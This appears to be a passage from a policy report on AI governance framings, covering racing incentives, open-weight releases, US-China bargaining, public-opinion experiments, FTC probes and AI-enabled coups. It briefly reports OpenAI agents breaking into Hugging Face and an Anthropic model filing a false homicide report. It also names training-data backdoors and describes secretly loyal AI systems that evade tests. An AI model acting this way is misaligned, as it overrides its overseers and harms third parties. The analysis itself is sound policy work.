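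Advanced chips score high on every factor. They are essential to both armies and businesses, only a few companies can make them, and better chips improve computers, machine tools and robots. One study found that chip companies capture most of the gains from their own research. That would weaken the infrastructure logic, but the other two would still apply.

Openly published safety research would score very differently, though Ding and Dafoe don't rate it and this use of their formula is only an illustration. The research is important if AI is dangerous, and it has a large externality because anyone can use the results. But Chinese developers can read an American paper as easily as American developers can, so its nationalization score is close to zero. The formula would therefore group it with basic science publications, which aren't strategic at all.

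Suppose a safety project would cost the US government $5 billion and bring benefits worth $4 billion to Americans and another $4 billion to the Chinese. A government that counted everyone's benefits would fund it, but one that counted only Americans' benefits would not. A government that regarded China's gain as America's loss would have even more reason to refuse.

The project can deserve funding despite a low strategic score, because Ding and Dafoe accept that an asset can merit support for its absolute benefits. A purely national view can also favour the project once it includes accidents that cross borders. If safer Chinese systems would spare Americans a further $2 billion of expected harm, the project would be worth $6 billion to Americans alone.

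### The race as an externality

A race is a kind of externality, because a company that hurries makes a disaster more likely for its rivals and for everyone else. The companies may not gain from racing, either. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) points out that they can all cut safety and still end up in much the same positions relative to one another.

Gan breaks a company's motives for hurrying into parts. In that model, a company accepts one more month of delay only if the delay reduces the total danger by more than a certain amount, which Gan calls a hurdle. For a company in a race,

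hurdle = Nr + κ(N − 1)π

N is the number of companies and r is the monthly discount rate, which measures impatience. π is the prize for commercial leadership as a share of the industry's value, and κ measures how much arriving early improves a company's odds of winning that prize. With three companies, a discount rate of 0.25 percent, a prize share of one half and κ at 7.5 percent a month, the hurdle is about 8.3 percent a month.

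Impatience accounts for only 0.25 points of this. Another 0.5 points arise because each company ignores the danger it creates for the other two. The remaining 7.5 points come from the chance to take the prize from a rival. A rule that applied to all three companies would leave only the impatience, so they would accept a delay even if it reduced the danger by far less.

When a company takes the prize from a rival, the rival's loss is also an externality. Society may not care which company wins, but the haste harms it. Liability would make each company account for more of the danger, but each would still have a reason to race for the prize. The exact split between the two externalities depends on how strong a contest Gan assumes.

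*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) presents a harder case for the externality framing. In the usual externality, the harm falls on a third party. Here a catastrophe would hurt every competitor equally, yet the prospect doesn't deter them. Suppose a disaster would take 100 points from each of two companies and has a 10 percent chance of happening whichever goes first. Going first earns a prize of 5 points. A company that goes first expects to lose 5 points, and one that lets its rival go first expects to lose 10. This 5-point difference stays the same however severe the disaster is.

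The danger drops out of each company's decision only if it expects its rival to go ahead anyway and be just as dangerous. If both would wait, neither loses anything by waiting. This is why an agreement is valuable, and why making companies pay for the damage might not be enough to stop a race.

A national government can force companies to follow a common rule, but there is no world government to tax the United States and China for the danger they impose on each other. They have to bargain, as Coase's rancher and farmer do. Bargaining is more realistic here than between an AI company and its possible victims, because there are only two main parties. But their bargain could still leave other countries at risk.

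### Should a developer publish a model's weights?

A model's weights are the numbers it learned in training. Anyone who has them can run and modify the model, and the developer can't take them back. Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*, a July 2026 open letter signed by more than 100 companies, supports publishing weights but acknowledges that developers can't control them after release. The table compares the four framings on whether a company should publish the weights of a frontier model.

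| Framing | Main worry | Key actor | Remedy | Blind spot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Externality | Strangers pay when someone misuses a model that nobody can recall | The developer | Release only after a risk assessment; liability | Foreign developers may publish a similar model anyway |
| Competitive dynamics | Each release pushes rivals to hurry | All the leading developers together | One release rule for everyone | Misuse by people outside the race |
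| National security | Hostile states and criminals get a copy that they can modify | Security agencies | Government testing; export controls | Honest users and defenders lose access too |
| Strategic advantage | The world builds on a rival's models, or a rival copies the leader's | The government and its leading companies | Publish to win users, or withhold to protect the lead | A model can be dangerous whoever leads |

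The externality framing can favour openness as well as secrecy. Centre for Future Generations warns that users can easily remove a published model's safeguards, and *Beyond the Binary* (2026) proposes tiers of openness based on the developer's evidence of safety. But publishing weights also brings benefits that the developer can't charge for. Cato Institute's *Open Source AI May Be a Solution, Not a Threat* treats the loss of innovation and liberty from restrictions as the greater risk. That judgment is plausible for today's weaker models, but it can't be a general rule, because more capable models could do more damage.

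Openness might even slow a race. In Gan's model, if all the companies published every advance at once, none could get ahead, and they would slow to the pace of the common rule. Real releases don't meet the conditions for this result. Companies publish late and keep some research private, and foreign rivals, which Gan's model leaves out, can use whatever the companies publish. Published weights also reveal much less than a full account of how a company made its model would.

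The Trump administration's review of frontier models reportedly exempts American open-weight models (Hess, 2026, *Open weight models excluded from US frontier model review*). From a security point of view, one would expect the government to examine these models most closely, because nobody can recall them once they are released. The exemption makes more sense as a way to promote American leadership in AI. In the industry letter that Microsoft (2026) posted, the signatories argue that this leadership depends more on an open ecosystem that spreads into every sector than on any single frontier model.

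They are also responding to China, whose open models have become more popular with American companies because they are cheap and good enough. In November 2026 the administration was considering whether to make companies disclose their use of Chinese models, according to Hindustan Times' *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use*. Some officials fear that American companies will become dependent on these models.

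This fear seems partly misplaced under Ding and Dafoe's theory. Germany needed new shipments of nitrates throughout the war, but a company that has downloaded a model can keep using it even if China stops publishing new ones. The company would become dependent later if it needed updates and had no other supplier. A more immediate risk is what Ding and Dafoe call the poisoned chalice, in which an adversary tampers with a component before the buyer gets it. For example, someone could alter a model's training data to leave a hidden backdoor.

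China faces the same choice. On October 16, 2026, its government proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including the weights of some models with at least 2 trillion parameters. According to The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026), the commerce ministry said it wanted to prevent attacks on infrastructure and keep AI under human control. But ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) calls the list these technologies would join a "toolbox of weaponizable dependencies", because it has mostly covered goods that give China leverage over its customers. The draft would exempt open-source technology that is already public and make other open-source exports easier to license. A criminal could still download the exempt models, so the exemption fits China's interest in winning users better than its stated concern about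 misuse.

The framings can work together in deciding whether to publish a model, because each supplies facts that are relevant to another. The harm from publishing an American model depends on whether a Chinese company has already published one that is just as capable. If it has, withholding the American model prevents little misuse and gives up its benefits. If the American model is much more dangerous than anything available, a wish to win foreign users is a poor reason to publish it. A government could therefore set a safety limit first and let companies compete for users with models that meet it.

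### Whose welfare counts?

That compromise works only if people agree on whose safety the limit should protect. The externality framing counts harm to strangers in any country, whereas Ding and Dafoe write for a strategist who serves one country. Gan's common rule is narrower still, because it maximises the AI companies' combined gains and leaves out losses to everyone else. Even that slow pace might therefore be too fast for the public.

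One could try to write the disagreement into a single formula:

value = gain at home + w × gain abroad − cost

Here w is the weight that a government gives to foreigners. At 1 the government treats everyone alike, at 0 it ignores foreigners, and at −1 it counts a rival's gain as an equal loss. The $5 billion safety project is worth $6 billion to Americans and $4 billion to the Chinese, so its net value in billions of dollars is 1 + 4w. The government should fund it unless w is below −0.25, so even a mildly hostile government would fund it. If a trade restriction gains Americans $10 billion and costs foreigners $15 billion, the United States should impose it only if w is less than two-thirds.

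The arithmetic is simple, but evidence about AI can't determine w. People who want their country to lead don't all choose a low w. Amodei argues that a lead for democracies would eventually benefit other countries too. Someone who gives everyone equal weight could accept that argument, but would have to ask whether people in those other countries would agree.

Much of the debate ignores countries other than the United States and China. Bennett School of Public Policy (2026) describes research on 1,041 policy documents from nine international bodies and argues that Western strategists are so preoccupied with those two countries that they fail to notice most of the world is building its own approach to governing AI. The other countries would share the danger from an AI race but have little say in how it ends.

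### Can a country seek global limits and still race?

Milton Mueller, who directs the Internet Governance Project, thinks the safety and race narratives about AI are incompatible. Writing for the project in August (2026), he described the first as a case for slower development and global cooperation, and the second as a case for each country to go as fast as it can. He accused the American government and the leading AI companies of trying to believe both.

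Mueller's main example is *Pacing the Frontier*, a letter that 1,324 employees of AI companies signed in July. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI research. Such an effort would need China's cooperation, but Anthropic also wants to deny China advanced chips. Mueller wrote that it is "hard to imagine a more incoherent policy stance". The signatories weren't speaking for their employers, but the criticism applies to Amodei, who has since argued for both policies.

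Mueller would drop both narratives and treat AI as part of a global digital economy, subject to ordinary market pressures. His proposal depends on his view, which he defends in *The Myth of AGI*, that fears of artificial general intelligence (AGI) rest on fallacies. If he is right, neither the global limits nor the race is needed. But less than two weeks before he published his criticism of the narratives, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into another company's systems. That break-in is a reason to worry about loss of control even without AGI.

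The charge of incoherence is too strong. *Against racing to AGI* describes supporters of a race as seeing a prisoner's dilemma, a view it then disputes. In this dilemma, each country does better by racing whatever the other does, although both would be better off if neither raced. Someone who believes this can consistently support racing today and ask for an enforceable limit on both countries. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit their missiles in 1972 while they were still competing.

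A leader can keep its lead under a common limit. In Gan's model, a company's odds of winning depend only on how far ahead or behind it is, so a rule that delays everyone by the same amount leaves the odds unchanged. The same could be true of countries if each could check that the other was obeying.

American and Chinese officials have shown that rivals can cooperate on at least some dangers. VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* reports that they agreed on a channel for AI incidents even though Trump refuses to share America's technological lead. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that each government would first have to make its own companies report serious incidents, and then the two would have to agree on when to notify each other. The channel falls far short of a limit on development. Chris McGuire, a former US National Security Council official, thinks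 the September summit may already have achieved nearly all that the relationship allows.

Mueller is right that each aim makes the other harder to achieve. Rendall and colleagues expect a race to make both countries more secretive and less able to cooperate on safety research. A limit that preserves the American lead would also appeal to Americans, but China might reject it for the same reason. McGuire points out that China is close enough to believe it can catch up, so accepting the limit would mean giving up that chance.

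Chips would probably be part of any bargain. If China offered to accept inspections and a limit on its most powerful models in return for access to American chips, a US government that cared most about the shared danger would seriously consider it, while one that cared most about its lead would probably refuse. Someone who wants both global limits and an American lead would have to decide how much of the lead to give up.

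## Do framings change what the public and legislators want?

Many American voters want both strict rules on AI and for the US to lead in AI. How a politician or pollster describes the problem might affect which one voters would give up. Researchers have tested this by giving randomly chosen groups different messages about AI. Pollsters have also tested it, often unintentionally, by asking about similar policies in different words.

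### Emails to state legislators

The best experiment on politicians took place in late 2021, a year before ChatGPT. For *Narratives and Expert Information in Agenda-setting*, Schiff and Schiff (2023) worked with an AI think tank to send one of six emails to each of about 7,300 American state legislative offices. Some emails told a story, some gave expert information, and the control emails only described the think tank. Each email also stressed either technological competition or ethics. One story was about growing competition between the United States and China, and another was about Robert Williams, whom police wrongly arrested because of facial recognition.

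Schiff and Schiff counted how many offices clicked on the links or signed up for a webinar about AI. Expert information raised engagement by 28 percent over the control, and stories by 34 percent. In both parties, the ethical emails did as well as the competitive ones, which warned about China.

These percentages are relative. If 10 percent of the control offices had clicked, a 34 percent increase would mean that 13.4 percent of the offices that received a story clicked. A click also doesn't show that the legislator agreed, and an assistant may have been the one who clicked. Framings that attract equal attention could still lead to very different policies. A legislator who reads about Williams might want to restrict facial recognition, while one who reads about China might want to fund AI research.

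### Does Congress follow the public?

In *Framing contestation and public influence on policymakers*, Schiff (2024) used keywords to identify three frames in tweets and newspaper articles about AI from 2017 to 2019. The innovation frame emphasises economic growth. The ethics frame covers bias, inequality, human rights and safety. The competition frame covers warnings that the United States could lose to China, so it corresponds to the strategic advantage framing. A tweet or article could contain more than one frame.

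| Source | All AI messages | Innovation | Ethics | Competition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public tweets | 4,895,518 | 925,642 (19%) | 242,804 (5%) | 189,640 (4%) |
| Tweets from Congress | 1,477 | 417 (28%) | 413 (28%) | 187 (13%) |
| *New York Times* articles | 5,773 | 5,170 (90%) | 3,921 (68%) | 3,957 (69%) |

The newspaper's percentages are high partly because a long article has more chances to include a keyword. In Congress, both the ethics and competition frames grew from almost nothing over the three years, ethics to about half of all tweets about AI and competition to about a quarter.

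Schiff then tested whether members of Congress tweeted more about AI in weeks when the public did. When public tweets rose by one standard deviation, a measure of how much they normally vary from week to week, Congress sent about 1.5 more AI tweets than its usual 6.7, an increase of 22 percent. The increase was 20 percent for the innovation frame alone, 13 percent for ethics and 4 percent for competition, but the ethics and competition results were not statistically significant. Congress had much less effect on the public, at 1 to 3 percent. A second model of effects in later weeks showed a similar pattern.

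Schiff concludes that the public influences how much attention Congress pays to AI in general and to innovation, but has no special influence on its attention to ethics. The evidence for a difference between innovation and ethics is weak. Congress sent only about two tweets a week with the ethics frame, so the 13 percent estimate is imprecise, and the true effect could be as large as the one for innovation. A product launch or a scandal could also prompt the public and Congress to tweet in the same week, without either influencing the other. The people who used the hashtag #AI in those years were probably more interested in the technology than most voters.

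### Warnings about China

Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe ran an early experiment on the idea of an arms race, which they describe in GovAI's *AI policy and U.S.-China relations*, part of a 2019 report. They told all their American respondents that leading analysts believed an AI arms race with China was beginning. Some respondents then read one of three short news articles:

- The United States should invest heavily in AI to stay ahead of China, with a quotation from a national security official.
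- An arms race could increase the risk of a catastrophic war, with a quotation from Elon Musk.
- An arms race could increase the risk of a catastrophic war, with a quotation from the physicist Stephen Hawking about using AI for the good of all people.

Respondents then considered two statements. One was that the United States should invest more in military AI, even if this made the arms race worse. The other was that it should work hard to cooperate with China, even if this meant giving up some American advantages. On average, respondents weakly agreed with both. Someone who agreed with one was about as likely as anyone else to agree with the other.

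Only the article that quoted Musk clearly changed opinions, by reducing support for military investment. GovAI puts the reduction at 27 percent but doesn't say what scale this refers to, so the figure can't be read as 27 in every hundred people changing their minds. The effect could also be due to chance. Three articles and two statements make six comparisons, and even if none of the articles had any effect, there would be roughly a one-in-four chance of at least one comparison passing the usual test of significance. The article that quoted Hawking gave the same warning about war and had no clear effect.

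The experiment also can't isolate the effect of arms race talk, because even people who read no article had just heard that a race was beginning.

America's New Majority Project, an advocacy pollster, found a larger shift when it asked Americans the same question twice. At first, 19 percent preferred policies that allowed rapid AI development and 66 percent preferred limits. After the pollster asked them to consider the threat of China becoming the world leader, 33 percent preferred rapid development and 50 percent preferred limits.

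This suggests that the strategic advantage framing can win people over, although limits remained more popular. But respondents heard only one side of the argument, and some may have guessed which answer the pollster wanted. The poll also had no comparison group that answered twice without hearing the warning, so it is hard to tell how much of the change the warning caused. Supporters of faster development seem to expect such warnings to work. Capelouto (2026), in *China becomes a scapegoat for US data center backlash*, cites a WIRED report that a group backed by technology figures paid influencers to make videos about the Chinese threat.

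Talk of rivalry can also make Chinese people less cautious about their personal data. In *US-China Tech Decoupling Increases Willingness to Share Personal Data in China*, researchers reminded randomly chosen internet users in China of the AI competition or of American sanctions. The reminders made people say they were more willing to share their data with private companies, probably because of nationalism. The study didn't measure whether they actually shared more.

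### Warnings about AI itself

Some critics say that talk of human extinction distracts people from the harm AI already does. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested this in three experiments with 10,800 people, mostly Americans. Each participant outside the control group saw five news headlines with short introductions about existential risk, immediate harms or the benefits of AI. The control group saw none.

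Headlines about existential risk raised people's ratings of AI's ability to cause a catastrophe by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. The headlines didn't consistently reduce concern about immediate harms. In one experiment, people who saw them rated those harms 0.42 points less serious on a ten-point scale, but this was no longer quite significant once Hoes and Gilardi allowed for the number of tests they ran. In a later, larger experiment, people rated the harms 0.11 points more serious, which could easily be chance. People still thought AI was more likely to cause immediate harms than existential ones, whichever headlines they saw.

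This is good evidence that people can worry about both. It doesn't fully answer the critics, because participants could rate every risk as serious, whereas legislators have limited time and research funders have limited money to divide among the risks.

People who know little about AI may be the easiest to persuade. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports surveys of 89 people who attended a Harvard event about the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Their median estimate of the chance that unimpeded AI development would cause extinction or severe disempowerment rose from 50 percent before the event to 70 percent after it. Among people with little knowledge of the topic, 60 percent raised their estimate and none lowered it, while 20 percent of self-described experts lowered theirs and none raised it. The attendees chose to come and were already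 unusually worried, so the size of the change is weak evidence about the general public.

Real incidents may persuade people better than predictions do. In July and August 2026, Engagious, a firm that tests political messages, held focus groups in which conservatives and liberals listened to arguments about AI. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) says that warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei were fairly convincing to liberals but not to conservatives. For the second round, the firm replaced the warnings with an account of how OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face. Most participants hadn't heard of the incident, many were horrified, and the risk of a catastrophe now seemed plausible to them.

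The groups were small, and the firm changed other parts of the script between the rounds, so the incident may not explain all of the difference between them. For example, the firm dropped the argument that AI makes people dumber because users didn't believe this was happening to them. In the first round, participants supported the six policies in the script whether or not they worried about a catastrophe. The policies included federal testing, incident reports and stronger export controls on chips. People may support a policy for reasons that have little to do with the framing its advocates chose.

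Some conservative men feared that nothing would restrain China if the United States regulated itself. Most of them wanted a binding international agreement, but a politician who heard only their fear about China might conclude that they wanted a race.

The externality framing has been tested less directly. Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025), in *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, come closest, because the pollution from AI's electricity use falls partly on outsiders. They surveyed 2,142 Americans and gave some of them a text about AI's energy use and emissions. The text lowered ratings of AI's environmental effect by 29 points on a scale from −100 to 100. Support for stricter environmental regulation of AI companies rose by only 5 points, from about 42 in the control group.

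A framing can therefore change what people believe about AI much more than it changes the policies they support. It made little difference whether a scientist or a journalist delivered the message. But the experiment tested beliefs about energy use, and an argument that developers should pay for the damage they cause might have had a different effect.

### How much do Americans want to lead?

RAND's *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* (2025) describes the public's answer to whether AI is a contest the country must win as "a resounding yes". RAND asked 2,000 Americans to rate the importance of US leadership in AI from 0 (unimportant) to 10 (critical to the national interest). Thirty-seven percent chose 10, and 72 percent chose 6 or higher.

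The public looks less enthusiastic in Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026), a June survey of 3,488 adults. In the survey, 43 percent said it was extremely or very important for the United States to be the world leader in developing AI, 34 percent said it was somewhat important, and 22 percent said it was not too important or not at all important.

The Pew and RAND surveys may have found much the same opinion. In Pew's survey, 77 percent thought leadership was at least somewhat important, close to the 72 percent in RAND's who gave a rating of 6 or higher out of 10, though a 6 isn't strong support. When American Compass, a conservative think tank, asked about "winning the AI race", only 54 percent said it was very or somewhat important. The word "race" may have put some people off, but the survey also offered different answer choices, so the comparison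 doesn't show how much the word mattered.

Opinions also vary by party and age. Fifty-four percent of Republicans told Pew that American leadership was extremely or very important, compared with 34 percent of Democrats. Fifty-six percent of adults aged 65 or older agreed, but only 26 percent of those under 30 did. Thirty-six percent of Americans thought China was already ahead in AI, so for them American leadership would mean catching up. Only 12 percent thought the United States was ahead.

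### Safety or the lead?

Unlike RAND and Pew, the polling company Change Research asked what people would give up in order to lead. *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* (Swartz, 2026) reports that in the company's April 2026 survey of 2,702 registered voters, most preferred stricter rules even if the United States might lose its lead to China. More Republicans supported the rules than opposed them. But in a survey a year earlier, most voters had also supported keeping America's lead and slowing China down, so voters who prefer stricter rules may still care who leads.

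Other polls show the same pattern. *Americans Prioritize AI Safety and Data Security* (Vigers and Lall) reports that 80 percent of adults in a Gallup survey wanted the government to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if AI developed more slowly, while 9 percent preferred speed. The Gallup question didn't mention China, but a Fox News poll did. About 2 in 10 voters in that poll preferred rapid progress to stay ahead of countries like China, while 8 in 10 preferred a careful approach (Balara, 2025). Mentioning China may have increased support for speed, but most voters still preferred caution.

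These questions leave respondents to imagine what falling behind would involve. Someone who pictures slightly worse chatbots will probably accept falling behind more readily than someone who pictures a Chinese military victory. The answers therefore show that most voters would accept some risk to the lead, but not how large a loss they would tolerate.

Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, used a method that depends less on a single question. In December 2025 they showed 14,239 people in seven countries pairs of imaginary proposals for regulating AI and asked which they preferred. Each proposal randomly combined three features:

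- its aim, either safety or innovation;
- who would be in charge, either governments or technology companies;
- whether the rules would be national or international.

A person might choose between international safety rules run by companies and national innovation rules run by a government. Because these features varied at random, the researchers could estimate how much each one affected people's choices.

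People chose proposals aimed at safety 12 percentage points more often than proposals aimed at innovation. That gap was about four times as large as the gap for either of the other two features. The preference for safety was strongest in Britain, Germany and the United States, weaker in India, and too small to be statistically significant in China. Political ideology made no clear difference.

Chinese respondents preferred national rules, and Americans had no clear preference between national and international ones. When Fox News (2026) polled American voters in May, 51 percent wanted the United States to coordinate with other countries and 49 percent wanted it to act independently. A government seeking a global limit would therefore start with a divided public at home, despite the broad support for safety.

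### Questions as framings

A poll question also frames an issue, because it names a problem and offers a limited set of remedies. In *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), the AI Policy Institute, an advocacy group, asked 1,007 likely voters about federal oversight of AI in eight ways. Support ranged from 59 to 78 percent. The table shows five of the questions.

| Question | For oversight | Against |
|---|---|---|
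| Mandatory standards or no regulation | 78% | 8% |
| Formal review, as for new drugs, or a light touch | 68% | 20% |
| Required or voluntary review | 65% | 22% |
| Standards led by government or by companies | 62% | 24% |
| Support or oppose federal national-security testing | 59% | 23% |

Voters favored oversight in every question, but the margin depended on how the question was posed. An advocate can get a larger margin by comparing mandatory standards with no regulation at all, which very few voters want. The appeal to national security also drew more support from Republicans, 65 percent of whom supported the security testing, compared with 56 percent of Democrats.

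Support for a local ban on data centres depends on the alternative offered. When the alternative was data centres with no AI-specific rules, 57 percent chose the ban. When it was data centres with guardrails, only 38 percent chose the identically worded ban. The options in Kahneman and Tversky's disease experiment were equivalent, but a data centre with guardrails really is different from one without them, so a voter could sensibly switch. A politician who hears only that 57 percent want a ban will miss that many of them would prefer data centres with guardrails.

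Poll questions can also treat the hardest part of a problem as settled. In ARI's *National Tracking Poll #2605066* (2026), a survey of Republican voters for an advocacy group, 81 percent said the government should be able to delay an AI system's release if national security experts had determined that it posed a serious cyber or biological threat. In the dispute over Fable 5, however, Anthropic and many security experts disagreed with the government about how dangerous the model was. The poll doesn't show what Republican voters would want when the danger is disputed.

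Naming a politician can also affect support. In the ARI survey, 77 percent of the same Republican voters supported President Trump negotiating an AI agreement with China. In the survey by America's New Majority Project, 82 percent of Republicans didn't trust the Chinese Communist Party to comply with an agreement to limit AI. Someone could sincerely hold both views, since they might trust Trump to get a good deal. But the ARI result may overstate how many Republicans would support the same agreement under another president.

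Many poll sponsors have an interest in the results. The reporter Rachyl Jones (2026), in *AI guardrails more popular than beating China, survey finds*, describes a poll for the Human Artistry Campaign, a coalition of creative organisations whose members' work is threatened by AI. The poll found strong support for guardrails and copyright protection. There is little reason to dismiss the finding, since it agrees with polls by Gallup and Fox News, but the coalition had an interest in asking about copyright.

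### From opinions to laws

A framing can attract attention and change opinions without affecting the law. Someone has to draft a bill, a committee has to take it up, and enough legislators have to vote for it. A legislator who agrees that AI is dangerous may still care more about taxes, or may face pressure from companies that most voters never hear about.

The dispute over state AI laws shows how hard it is to trace a law to a framing. Supporters of a ten-year ban on such laws argued that the country needed it to beat China, but Congress didn't enact it, as *Mutually Assured Deregulation* notes. Toscano and Stone write in *The Artificial Politics of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) that Republican leaders twice failed to attach limits on state laws to must-pass bills. In the AI Policy Institute's later poll, only 16 percent of voters wanted to bar states from regulating AI. Public opinion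 may have helped defeat the proposals, but state politicians also had their own reasons to protect their powers. President Trump then signed an executive order that told officials to propose a "minimally burdensome" national policy.

The Annenberg Public Policy Center found in early 2026 that majorities across the political spectrum thought the government had done too little to regulate AI. Public support for regulation still hadn't produced a federal AI law by mid-October 2026. Voters who want stricter AI rules can still choose candidates for other reasons.

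Events can change officials' views without any campaign to reframe the issue. *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (2025) compares surveys from 2022 and 2023, before and after ChatGPT became widely known. In that time, Republican local officials moved to majority support for regulation. The surveys can't separate the effect of using the technology from the effect of the arguments that followed ChatGPT's release, and they didn't measure whether officials enacted the policies they supported.

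A more direct test would be to send different messages to randomly chosen legislators and then track the bills they sponsor. Even an experiment as large as the one by Schiff and Schiff might be too small. Suppose that each of the three kinds of email went to about 2,400 offices, and that 2 percent of the control offices, or about 49, would sponsor an AI bill in the following year. If stories increased sponsorship by 30 percent, slightly less than they increased engagement, about 63 offices would sponsor one. A gap that large would appear by chance about one time in six even if the stories had no effect. Researchers would probably get clearer results by measuring something legislators do more often, such as asking questions about AI in hearings.

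## What do these framings leave out?

Voters and legislators also care about matters that fit none of the four main framings well, such as who gets the money from AI and how chatbots affect their own users.

### Who gains and who loses

Suppose an AI service does a translator's work for $5,000 a year instead of $60,000. The customers save $55,000, while the translator finds another job that pays $35,000 and loses $25,000. The country is $30,000 a year better off, and someone with the externality framing sees nothing to correct. Economists call the translator's loss a pecuniary externality because it happens through prices, and someone else gains at least as much. Pigou's taxes are for damage like smoke, which has no matching gain.

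People with the other framings overlook the translator for simpler reasons. Those who want their country to lead look at national totals, security officials look for attackers, and people who fear a race look at its speed.

A government could extend the externality framing by giving more weight to poorer people's losses. In this example, the AI service would do more harm than good if a dollar mattered more than 2.2 times as much to the translator as to the customers. But taxing some of the gains to compensate the translator would be cheaper than blocking the service, and AI regulators don't set taxes.

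The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the AI industry, argues that the arms-race story also shields companies from accountability. Once officials treat the companies' success as a security goal, the companies can expect public support, and anyone who wants to restrain them seems to be harming the country. Opponents used the race as a key argument against a federal data protection law, a package of antitrust reforms in 2022 and an AI accountability bill. It wasn't their only argument, so it may not have decided the outcome.

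Strategic importance also protects companies less reliably than AI Now suggests. It protects them mainly while they do what the government wants. AI Now itself points out that Nvidia lost a huge market because of export controls, and in 2026 the Pentagon used security powers against Anthropic.

Reis (2025), in *AI Workers, Geopolitics, and Algorithmic Collective Action*, gives a more general reason why governments are lenient with AI companies: states gain power from strong companies, so they often prefer to rely on them. Reis therefore looks to the companies' researchers and engineers to influence them, because their skills are scarce. In 2018, Google employees pressed the company to withdraw from Project Maven, a Pentagon AI programme. But the AI Now Institute notes that in February 2025 Google dropped its ban on using its AI for weapons, despite employee protests.

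### Ordinary law for the same companies

Rights don't fit easily into the externalities framing, which treats harms as costs. A court can award damages for Robert Williams's wrongful arrest, but a right is supposed to protect people even when violating it would save money. Security officials could add citizens' rights to the things they protect, but they would then have to restrain their own surveillance.

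Consumer law already deals with some of this. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against unfair practices and deceptive ones, such as misleading customers about what a product can do. It began looking into AI companies before OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face in July 2026, according to The Indian Express' *US FTC investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over potential consumer harms*. The investigation became public on September 30, the day after the White House accord, according to Ruberry's (2026) *US watchdog to investigate AI labs for potential consumer harms*.

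Two weeks later the FTC sent Anthropic and OpenAI demands for information about safety incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy, each more than 50 pages long. On October 26 it demanded testimony from Anthropic's executives, Curi (2026) reported in *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*. The safety incidents included a false homicide report that one of Anthropic's models sent to the Philadelphia police. By November 4 the FTC had announced no formal action against either company, according to Infobae's *Directivos de Anthropic van a declarar en investigación sobre la seguridad* (2026).

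Andrew Ferguson, the FTC's chairman, says he will resist "anthropomorphising" AI agents. In The Straits Times' *US trade commission chair suggests AI developers should be liable*, he suggests that the developers who instruct the agents would be liable, and says audit trails show that the agents were following instructions. This approach stops a company from blaming its software, but it is less helpful to engineers, because an agent can follow its instructions in ways nobody wanted.

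Ferguson used to take a narrower view of developers' liability. In 2024 he dissented when the FTC penalised Rytr, whose AI writing tool could produce fake customer reviews. As Zweifel-Keegan recalls in *The FTC says your company's agents are your problem*, he argued that an unfair practice must cause substantial injury that people can't avoid, and that a developer shouldn't be liable because others might misuse a general-purpose tool. The two positions are compatible if the developer was running the agent, but they leave the developer's liability unclear if a customer was running it.

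Two parts of the US government have treated Anthropic differently. The Pentagon penalised it for the limits it had put on Claude, while the FTC is investigating whether weak safeguards hurt consumers. Anthropic has told investors that the investigation could force it to change how it designs its models.

Consumer law mostly applies after harm has occurred, so it can't replace testing before release. It is also subject to politics. A New York Times report carried by The Indian Express describes Ferguson as aligned with Trump's priorities, and Trump and his allies have cited agencies like the FTC as a substitute for new rules. But states can act independently. In October, eight attorneys general sued OpenAI under consumer protection laws, according to Engadget's *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic following safety failures*.

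### Power inside the winning side

People who want a particular country or company to lead usually treat it as a single actor. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025), in *AI-Enabled Coups*, consider what a few people inside it could do. Like Aschenbrenner, they worry that AI could free plotters from needing other people's cooperation, and they describe three ways this could happen:

- A leader replaces soldiers and officials with AI systems that are openly loyal to that leader.
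- Someone at an AI company gives its systems a secret loyalty, which tests miss and which the systems build into their successors.
- A small group has exclusive access to AI that is far better than anyone else's at planning, hacking or designing weapons.

The four framings leave out this danger because their remedies depend on people who could be plotting. Governments enforce liability and safety rules, and security agencies decide who may use a dangerous model. Some remedies for racing could help a plot, since merging rivals or giving one of them a long lead concentrates access to such models.

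The national security framing is the easiest to extend to coups, because security agencies already guard against disloyal insiders. They would also have to protect the constitution, including from their own superiors. Davidson and colleagues want AI systems that refuse to help with a coup, audits for hidden loyalties, and access for several parts of government instead of one. However, the Pentagon has objected to a model that refuses some orders, and secrecy that keeps out spies also leaves fewer people to notice a plot.

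The open takeover would require armies and ministries to give AI much more of their work than they do now. Exclusive access requires less change from the present, because companies already have stronger models than they have released.

### Countries outside the leading group

Most countries neither build the most powerful AI models nor write the rules for those who do. When the US government shut down Fable 5 in June 2026, users everywhere lost access, and other governments had no say. The externality framing covers harm to people abroad, but they may struggle to collect damages.

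Many governments have responded by applying the strategic advantage framing to themselves. Nvidia encourages them to build "sovereign AI", a term it coined for a country's ability to produce its own AI with its own infrastructure and workforce. The AI Now Institute points out that Nvidia sells the chips this requires. In 2025 the European Commission announced a €20 billion plan for "gigafactories", each with 100,000 AI chips. That is less than a twentieth of what four American companies planned to spend in 2026 alone. Jeffrey Ding's version of the framing is more useful for countries that can't outspend the leaders, because they can benefit from adopting AI widely without inventing it.

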